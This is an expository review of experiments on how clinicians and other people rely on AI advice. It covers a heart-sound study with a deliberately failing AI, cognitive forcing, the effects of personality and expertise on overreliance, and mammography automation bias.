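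*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on whether clinicians' reliance on AI advice depends on its quality. Clinicians chose treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some received a list of options from an AI. Seeing the list raised the share of clinicians who chose one of the listed options from 29.7% to 57.2% when the options were good, and from 1.8% to 17.8% when they were poor. The two increases did not differ significantly, which suggests that the clinicians had trouble telling good advice from bad. However, the experiment included only three cases of each kind, and the increase was larger for good advice, so it could have missed a real difference.

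### Why self-confidence matters as much as trust

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI has to decide which of them is more likely to be wrong. Her decision depends on how good she thinks the AI is and how good she thinks she is.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a heart sound is normal or abnormal. Let h be the share of cases that she gets right alone and a the share that the AI gets right, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is she is

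h(1 − a) ÷ [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

When a reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer is right more than half the time if she is more accurate than the AI overall. If she is right 75% of the time and the AI 60%, she is right in 67% of their disagreements and should usually keep her own answer.

Now suppose she knows that the AI is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right only 55% of the time. On those figures, she would expect to be right in only 45% of disagreements, so she defers to the AI. Her trust in the AI matches its accuracy, but she still relies on it too much. Better information about the AI would not help, because her mistake is to underestimate her own accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) analyses inappropriate reliance by comparing both the person's confidence and the AI's confidence with how often each is correct.

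### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested how trust and self-confidence change when an AI gets steadily worse. Each of the 48 participants judged 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who were still training under supervision, and 11 experienced physicians.

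The AI was a simulated classifier, not a language model. It judged each recording "normal" or "abnormal" without giving reasons, and the researchers had edited its verdicts by hand to control how many were wrong. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken.

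Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could change their minds. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two tests of whether human oversight works: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people's unaided first answers, whose accuracy did not change significantly across the blocks.

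The last block measures overreliance unusually directly. Every AI verdict was wrong and there were only two options, so every wrong answer matched the AI's verdict. Participants followed about 42% of these verdicts. For those who answered before seeing the verdict, it differed from their first answer only when that answer was right, so every time they switched, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

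Few participants realised that the system was failing, although participants rejected more than half of its verdicts in the last block. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported one when the researchers asked directly about changes. Overriding individual verdicts is evidently a different task from concluding that the system has broken. A participant could attribute each disagreement to a difficult recording and never consider the disagreements together.

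### Confidence fell before trust

Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. In Lee and See's terms, this trust had very poor resolution. Average confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 3.39 to 3.04.

Among participants who first answered without the AI, confidence in those answers was significantly lower by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

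The formula for disagreements shows why this could happen to a sensible person. The table applies it to a hypothetical physician who is right 75% of the time when working alone.

| AI accuracy | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal | Expected disagreements in ten | Chance that she is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 67% |
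| 50% | 3 | 2 | 5.0 | 75% |
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 100% |

The physician can see how often the AI disagrees with her, but not who is right. If she believes it is 96% accurate, she should think she is right in only 11% of disagreements. A rise from three disagreements in ten to four or five would then look to her like evidence that she is doing badly. Her own poor performance becomes a strained explanation only in the last block, because even a physician who guessed at random would expect about five disagreements in ten.

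On this account, the accuracy figure given to participants caused much of the harm. The experiment can't confirm this because no group saw the same verdicts without the figure. The evidence that confidence fell before trust is also weaker than it seems. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, and trust ratings varied much more from person to person. A fall in trust would therefore have taken longer to reach statistical significance even if both had fallen together.

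The experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the results. Total failure and mismatched pictures appeared together, so it is impossible to tell which of them affected participants in the last block. Participants heard isolated recordings in a quiet room, without the patient or any other clinical information. Real systems may also fail more subtly than this one, which became wrong about everything within 40 cases.

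### Cognitive forcing

Schlicker and colleagues had expected that participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer would resist its errors better. The idea comes from cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept an answer. In medicine it has included checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor stops to reconsider a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people seldom evaluate each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but sometimes failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

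Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
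| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with the AI and forcing than with no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Since about a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the remaining meals was roughly 72% without forcing and 67% with it.

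The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong, so hospital staff might look for ways around such designs.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the order of judgement affects experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an image-recognition system. Those who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers, and they found the AI less useful. Answering first did not make the task take longer.

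A radiologist who disagrees more with both right and wrong AI advice seems to have a lower threshold for disagreeing (response criterion), but is not necessarily better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity). Whether disagreeing more is an improvement depends on how accurate she is compared with the AI. In this experiment, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its findings at the start performed slightly better at diagnosis.

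### Did answering first help?

In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. Even so, answering first is unlikely to have improved accuracy much in that block.

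This seems to conflict with the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, in which more people deferred to the AI when it answered first, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Schlicker and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal | Diagnose 12 skin photographs, from two options (lay people) or hundreds (physicians) |
| AI accuracy | Fell from 90% to 0% | Steady, at 83% for lay people and about 79% for physicians |
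| Advice | A verdict | A verdict with a confidence score, and for most participants an explanation |
| Sample | 30 physicians and 18 final-year students | 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians |
| After seeing the AI first | One answer | A second answer with the AI hidden |

The two sets of results may be compatible without any special explanation. The uncertain result in the dermatology study concerned deference, and the order of judgement made no significant difference to final accuracy in that study either.

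If order does affect deference, the kind of advice could explain why its effect was larger in the dermatology study. The increase among physicians there was largest with written explanations. A persuasive text might change how a physician sees the photograph, while the word "abnormal" gives her much less information. The heart-sound experiment can't test this, because it had no written explanations.

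The relative skill of the person and the AI probably matters too. The physicians in the dermatology study seldom named the right disease without help, so the first answer they committed to was usually wrong. In the later heart-sound blocks, people's own answers were better than the AI's. Answering first should have helped most under those conditions, so its failure to help there is more informative.

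Answering first can protect a reviewer only if she is willing to keep her answer. The veterinary radiologists were specialists doing their usual work and seldom changed their minds. In the heart-sound experiment, almost half of the participants had no professional experience, and all the participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. They may have formed good first answers and then abandoned them. Schlicker and colleagues found the same results after adjusting for work experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians, their experiment could easily have missed a difference.

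A trial with a language model also gives little support for having clinicians answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders among 70 clinicians who worked with a customised version of GPT-4. Their summary of the results reports diagnostic accuracy of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. These averages combine cases where the AI was right and wrong, so they can't show whether answering first helped clinicians catch its errors.

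Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first might still be worthwhile because it keeps diagnostic skills in use. In the closest test so far, reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, the 474 who returned judged new claims without AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, though the difference was not quite significant. However, participants had practised on only ten claims, which is very little compared with years of clinical work.

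### When AI removes "I don't know"

Participants in the heart-sound experiment became less confident as the AI contradicted them. But an AI can make people more confident when they have no answer of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

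In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. Another experiment also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and found this pattern when no money was at stake:

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Average confidence was very close to accuracy without AI, but more than seven times as high as accuracy with it. People also gave fewer correct answers in total when they used AI, so it must have led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

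Marcoccia and colleagues then offered ten cents for each correct answer, charged ten cents for each wrong one, and let participants decline questions without gain or loss. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI consulted it slightly less often, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. Under those rules, the average participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for the average participant without it.

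In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does when a clinician opens a draft. Without payments, people declined 1% of questions, down from 35%. Payments and a reminder with every question raised this to only 7%.

The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that, so, like the physicians in the Lahore trial, they may have deferred sensibly given what they knew about AI. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right. Film trivia is also very different from medicine.

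They also suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer, but higher confidence alone could explain their results. If a person answers whenever her confidence is above 20, and AI raises her confidence from 15 to 70, she will start answering without any change in her threshold. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how confident people are when they decide to answer, with and without AI. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Payments or rules might correct a threshold that is too low, but someone who is wrongly confident needs better information about the AI.

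Clinicians who are unsure often order another test or ask a colleague. Fogliato and colleagues let the veterinary radiologists in their study mark any finding on which they wanted a second opinion. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to ask for a second opinion. Recording an answer first may have made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but also less willing to admit doubt.

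## Personality and thinking style

In the heart-sound experiment, participants followed about 42% of the AI's verdicts when every verdict was wrong. Everyone may have followed the AI about four times in ten, or some people may have followed it nearly always and others almost never. If reviewers differ that much, a hospital might want to know which of them are likely to miss errors. Researchers have looked for sources of such differences in people's personality, enjoyment of thinking, attitudes to machines and reasoning ability.

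### Four kinds of difference

Broad personality traits are tendencies that show up in most areas of a person's life. Psychologists usually measure five, known as the Big Five. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, describe people high in openness as curious and eager for new experiences. Conscientious people are organised, meticulous and reliable, extraverted people are energetic and assertive, and agreeable people are warm, friendly and helpful. People high in neuroticism are anxious and moody.

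Thinking dispositions are narrower than personality traits and describe how a person likes to deal with problems. Need for cognition is a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider opinions and evidence that conflict with one's own. Attitudes to machines include a general propensity to trust them and complacency potential, which is a tendency to monitor automation too little. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning.

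| Kind | Measure | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | Conscientiousness | "Does a thorough job" |
| Thinking disposition | Need for cognition | "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much" (reversed) |
| Thinking disposition | Actively open-minded thinking | "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (reversed) |
| Attitude to machines | Propensity to trust | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" |
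| Attitude to machines | Complacency potential | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" |
| Ability | Fluid intelligence | Bud is to flower as child is to what? |

Only the last of these has a right answer. For the others, people rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers reverse the scores of statements that express the opposite of the trait. The need for cognition item comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Anyone who wants to seem thoughtful can easily tell how to answer that item.

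In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) tested ten new questionnaire statements on 475 online workers. The statements formed two nearly unrelated scales, one about handing work to automation and the other about watching it afterwards. Scores on the watching scale correlated only weakly with propensity to trust (0.16).

People who thought monitoring was a waste of time also said they would do less of it in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy (correlation −0.38). But both measures came from the same questionnaire. Merritt and colleagues did not observe anyone monitoring a machine, and they recommend that other researchers do so.

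### Two wrong answers as a test

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) compared personality questionnaires with a more direct test. The 147 online participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms and a set of rules that determined which medicines would work. Each recommendation from the simulated AI had a 60% chance of being the best medicine, a 20% chance of being a less effective one and a 20% chance of being a wrong one.

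The researchers calculated how often each participant followed a recommendation that was not the best, and labelled the half with the higher rates "overreliers". This measure counted people as relying too much even if they checked a second-best medicine, found that it worked and looked no further. Before the task, participants answered four questions about need for cognition and ten about the Big Five personality traits. Overreliers scored lower on need for cognition (p = 0.038) and openness (p = 0.020). The other four traits had no significant link to overreliance.

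These results are weak. In a sample of 147, those p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.17 and 0.19. They are also the two smallest p-values out of six, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

The direct test used probe questions, which looked like the other puzzles but came with deliberately wrong advice. After two probes, the researchers could tell overreliers from the rest with 92% accuracy. Adding need for cognition, openness, response time and general reliance on the AI did not improve that figure. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 implies that classifying everyone with below-average need for cognition as an overrelier would have been right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

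Easy probes identified overreliers better than hard probes did. This fits the researchers' prediction that most people rely on an AI when a puzzle is hard, but only overreliers do so when the puzzle is easy.

The 92% figure probably makes the probes look slightly better than they are, because the researchers defined the groups by behaviour over the first ten minutes, which included the probes. More importantly, a probe has a large built-in advantage over a questionnaire because it measures the same behaviour, with the same AI, in the same session. Personality could still be one reason people overrely on AI, even if a questionnaire adds nothing once researchers have watched them work.

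### Adapting the help to the person

In a second experiment with 526 people, Swaroop and colleagues used two probes to classify each participant as an overrelier or not after about six minutes, then changed how the AI helped them. The version for overreliers showed a recommendation only when the AI was certain. The version for everyone else always showed one, usually before the participant answered. Some people in each group received the version meant for the other group, some always saw the recommendation first, and some got a random mixture that included puzzles without AI help. The table shows how many percentage points participants scored above or below the AI's accuracy.

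| Help received | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Version designed for overreliers | +3 | +8 |
| Version designed for the others | −3 | +5 |
| Recommendation always first | −3 | +9 |
| Random mixture | −10 | +9 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the version designed for them than with any of the other three. The other participants did about equally well with all four versions, but they averaged 51 seconds per puzzle with the version designed for them and 40 seconds with the one designed for overreliers.

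Swaroop and colleagues conclude that personalised help improves performance. The table also supports a simpler policy of giving everyone the overreliers' version, which worked best for overreliers and let the others work faster without a significant loss of accuracy. However, the researchers had made the AI uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so this version hid all the wrong advice and nothing else. Real systems lack that advantage. If a language model could identify its own errors that reliably, its developers could remove them from the draft before any reviewer saw it.

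The links with personality changed between the experiments. In the second, overreliers no longer scored significantly lower on need for cognition (p = 0.13) or openness. They scored lower on neuroticism and higher on agreeableness, neither of which had shown a significant link before. They also scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, which the first experiment had not measured. That link (p < 0.001) seems the most promising, but it needs to be tested again, since the links from the first experiment did not replicate. The agreeableness result may partly reflect trust, because the ten-question personality test measures agreeableness with only two statements, one of which is that the person "is generally trusting".

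### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a real language model and found stronger links with individual differences. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask GPT-4o for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

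The first of three experiments had 359 participants. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a conventionally large difference (Cohen's h = 0.81). Participants with access consulted the AI on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the AI's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give to these puzzles without help, and people without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Many who "surrendered" may have agreed with a mistake they had already made.

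The researchers then pooled all three experiments and a small extra sample, totaling 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. The odds of a right answer were 16 times higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Each increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI multiplied that ratio by 2.81 (95% confidence interval 2.36 to 3.34). The same increase in need for cognition multiplied it by 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), and in fluid intelligence by 0.69 (0.57 to 0.83).

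An odds ratio of 16 is the difference between solving 80% of puzzles and solving 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If that is the gap for an average person, and each measure widens or narrows it equally at both ends, the results imply the following gaps.

| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 41 | 60 | 74 |
| Need for cognition | 63 | 60 | 57 |
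| Fluid intelligence | 66 | 60 | 54 |

On these figures, the AI's accuracy affects the performance of people who love thinking almost as much as it affects that of people who avoid it. Trust in AI matters far more, but participants rated their trust *after* doing the puzzles. Someone who had just copied several answers from the AI might well report trusting it, so some of the link could come from reliance increasing trust.

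The result for fluid intelligence also has more than one explanation. A person who can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle does not need correct advice and can recognise wrong advice, so her scores will barely depend on the AI, even if she is not at all sceptical of it. A clinician checking a diagnosis would presumably get equivalent protection more from medical knowledge than from skill at puzzles.

### Asking for advice and following it

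In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to consult the AI (odds ratio 0.65 per standard deviation). After consulting it, they were not significantly less likely to adopt its answer (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51). The second experiment also found no significant link between need for cognition and following the AI's advice after consulting it.

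*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people with a higher opinion of AI's capabilities asked for its advice more often. However, their attitudes and demographics were largely unrelated to how much they relied on the advice, though frequent users relied on it slightly more (a correlation of 0.16).

The puzzle results are of limited use for predicting how well people review AI drafts. A thoughtful person can protect herself from AI errors in a puzzle by not opening the chat window, but she can't avoid reading an AI draft when her job is to check it.

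Avoiding the AI is a good strategy only if the AI performs poorly. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants without a time limit who consulted the AI at least twice solved 80.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it at most once solved about 51.5%. At those rates, the frequent users would solve more puzzles with any AI that was right more than about 52% of the time. A questionnaire that identifies people who defer to AI therefore does not necessarily identify poor reviewers.

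### Questionnaires that predict other questionnaires

Personality seems to predict what people say about AI better than how they use it. Sharan and Romano asked 171 adults to guess whether the next card in a sequence would be higher or lower than the last. About two thirds received random hints that were presented as coming from earlier players or an AI. None of the Big Five traits predicted how often people followed the hints. In one analysis, people higher in neuroticism reported less trust in the hints but did not follow them significantly less often.

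In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), more agreeable and more conscientious people reported greater trust in an AI assistant. However, reliance on the assistant in that experiment was linked to trust in its competence, not to emotional trust.

*I Can't Take This Anymore!* surveyed 331 online workers in the United States about their tolerance of AI "hallucinations", output that is false or makes no sense. More conscientious people were less tolerant (a standardised coefficient of −0.37), and more agreeable people were more tolerant (0.31). The paper also reports weaker links with openness and extraversion as support for its hypotheses, but their p-values of 0.064 and 0.086 come from one-sided tests and would be about 0.13 and 0.17 in the usual two-sided test. Neuroticism showed no significant link.

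Another reason for caution about that survey is that its more conscientious participants described themselves as much less agreeable (a correlation of −0.43), whereas personality studies usually find a slight positive correlation between the two traits. Careless answers or a scoring problem could produce this pattern. Even if the results are right, people can only tolerate or resent errors they have noticed, so a conscientious clinician who is angry about one false diagnosis in a draft might still miss the next.

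*Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making* (Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, 2026) examines mindfulness, a trait that should matter if lapses of attention cause reviewers to miss errors. The mindfulness questionnaire includes statements such as "I find myself doing things without paying attention". The researchers asked 549 professionals in the United Kingdom to divide a marketing budget among four products, then showed them a recommendation from ChatGPT and let them revise their decision, which 28.4% did.

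Neither mindfulness (p = 0.83) nor confidence in one's own creativity had a significant effect by itself on whether people revised. The link between mindfulness and revision did depend on creative confidence (interaction p = 0.034). But when the researchers split the sample into people with high and low creative confidence, mindfulness had no significant effect in either group. The interaction also lost significance in a larger model that included a third trait.

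This null result is poor evidence that mindful people miss as many AI errors as others. Francis Xavier and colleagues counted any change to the budget as a revision, including a move away from the AI's recommendation, and did not vary its quality. A participant who spotted a flaw in the recommendation and kept her original budget would be recorded the same way as one who never read it and kept hers. The researchers say their results concern whether people reconsider, not whether they accept advice or make better decisions.

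### Almost no evidence from clinicians

The studies by Swaroop, Shaw and Nave, Merritt, Francis Xavier, Sharan and Romano, and the hallucination survey had 3,571 participants in total. None recruited clinicians to review text written by a language model. Most participants were online workers or volunteers, and they solved puzzles, played a card game, divided a budget or filled in questionnaires. Shaw and Nave's participants used a language model, but they asked it for answers to short puzzles and did not review a document.

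*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, is a rare study of need for cognition among clinicians. Its researchers hypothesised that the trait would increase both trust in the AI and reliance on it, partly because earlier work had found that people who enjoy thinking are more willing to take expert advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the more common view that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI. The two views are compatible if people who enjoy thinking are better at telling good advice from bad, and so follow more of the good and less of the bad.

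Need for cognition may also affect who benefits from a remedy. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than people with a low need. If clinicians respond the same way, forcing would be less effective for reviewers with a low need for cognition, who need the most help.

Trait effects are likely to be smaller among clinicians than among the general public, because medical schools select for academic ability and hard work. When people vary less on a trait, it can explain less of the variation in their behavior. If need for cognition varied only 60% as much among clinicians as among online workers, a correlation of 0.17 would shrink to about 0.10, and researchers would need nearly 800 clinicians to detect it reliably.

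### Trait or state?

A trait stays with a person from one task to the next, while a state depends on the task and the day. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes a similar distinction for trust, which can come from a person's disposition, the situation or experience with a system. If overreliance is a trait, a hospital could test its reviewers once and give those prone to it different work. If it is a state, the same person might review well on Monday morning and poorly on Friday night, so the hospital would do better to change the work.

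Supporters of the trait view can point out that weak correlations are partly a product of poor measurement. Suppose the true correlation between need for cognition and overreliance is −0.3. Suppose also that a short questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and that an overreliance rate based on a few wrong recommendations has a reliability of 0.5, where 1 means free of random error. Researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of

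−0.3 × √(0.7 × 0.5) ≈ −0.18,

which is about what Swaroop and colleagues found in their first experiment. Participants also behaved consistently enough for two probes to predict most of the classifications. But the session lasted only 20 minutes, and someone who is bored or in a hurry at the start is likely to be so at the end.

Swaroop and colleagues suspect that overreliance depends on the task, the form of the AI's help and how a person feels that day. In both of their experiments, overreliers reported putting in less effort and feeling they had less choice about taking part. That sounds more like the mood of someone doing an online job for a flat fee than a personality trait, although they answered after the task and may have been rationalising their behaviour.

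Experiments that change people's circumstances provide better evidence that missing AI errors reflects a temporary state. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In their third, they paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer, payment and feedback raised the share who rejected it from 20.0% to 42.3%.

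The pooled analysis compares circumstances and personal differences on the same scale, using cases in which someone consulted the AI and the AI was wrong. An odds ratio above 1 means that people were more likely to adopt the wrong answer than to reject it and solve the puzzle.

| | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI (per standard deviation) | 4.36 | 2.95 to 6.46 |
| Need for cognition (per standard deviation) | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
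| Fluid intelligence (per standard deviation) | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 30-second limit | 3.19 | 1.03 to 9.88 |
| Payment and feedback | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.93 |

By this measure, payment and feedback helped about as much as an extra standard deviation of fluid intelligence, although the estimates of their effects are much less certain. Need for cognition looks more important here than in the earlier analysis, perhaps because people only counted as resisting if they also solved the puzzle. Feedback may have worked by telling participants how often the AI was wrong rather than by making them try harder. Either way, it changed their behaviour, presumably without changing their personality.

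The form of the AI's help also had a large effect. In the second alien experiment, people whom the probes had classified as *not* overreliant later followed 18% of wrong recommendations if they received the random mixture of help, but 41% if they received the version designed for them. Swaroop and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis and suggest that people given the mixture had learned to check the AI's answers.

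Even a reviewer who repeatedly accepts errors may not be overreliant by personality. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that people short of time may simplify their work regardless of how much they trust the model, and that beginners may accept wrong output because they have no basis for judging it. A junior doctor on a busy ward could show both patterns for a year, then lose them when she changes jobs.

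Overall, the evidence suggests that both the person and the circumstances matter, but it can't show how much of the difference between people lasts. None of these experiments tested the same people again on another day. Such a test would be simple to interpret. Let T be the variation between people that lasts, S the variation that belongs to one session, and E random error. Two measurements in the same session should then have a correlation of (T + S) ÷ (T + S + E), and measurements from different sessions a correlation of T ÷ (T + S + E). Dividing the second by the first gives

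T ÷ (T + S),

the share of the differences seen in a session that is a stable trait. If the two correlations were 0.8 within a session and 0.3 between sessions a month apart, that share would be about 38%. A hospital that tested its reviewers once a year would then be sorting them more by the day of the test than by any lasting difference between them.

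## Expertise, AI training and warnings

A hospital can do little to change its reviewers' personalities, but it can teach them medicine, teach them about AI or put a warning on every draft. Suppose an AI-drafted discharge letter tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The drug should be taken once a week, and a daily dose can kill. Four things could help a doctor catch the error before she signs.

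| What she has | How it helps with the methotrexate error | Steps it should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | She knows that arthritis patients take the drug weekly | Doubting the line and deciding that it is wrong |
| Experience in practice | She has signed hundreds of these prescriptions, and "daily" looks odd at once | Doubting the line quickly |
| Knowledge of how AI fails | She knows that drafts sometimes alter doses, so she reads those lines closely | Reading the line |
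| Practice at reviewing AI output | She routinely opens the prescription beside the letter, and rereads the saved version | Checking and correcting |

A reviewer who knows that AI alters doses will know to check them, but may still not recognise a wrong one. A senior doctor may have plenty of medical knowledge and experience but little idea how a language model fails, while a junior who has used chatbots since school may understand those failures but have less medical knowledge and experience. Experiments that compare seniors with juniors mostly test medical knowledge and experience together.

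### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

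| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored within three points of each other. A hospital that audited only those cases would conclude that beginners with AI are as good as experts.

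The experiment has no unaided scores, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Suppose beginners working alone would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly and experts 70%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered the beginners' score by about 30 percentage points and the experts' by about 25. Most of the gap between the two groups' scores on mammograms with wrong suggestions would reflect skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to bad advice.

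The AI was also simulated, and it gave only a category, so radiologists had no text or reasons to examine. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

### Newer tests of experience

An experiment with written cases found much stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents descriptions of 15 fictional breast imaging cases. ChatGPT had written the cases, and each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were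 in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast radiology rotation.

| Share of correct management decisions | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

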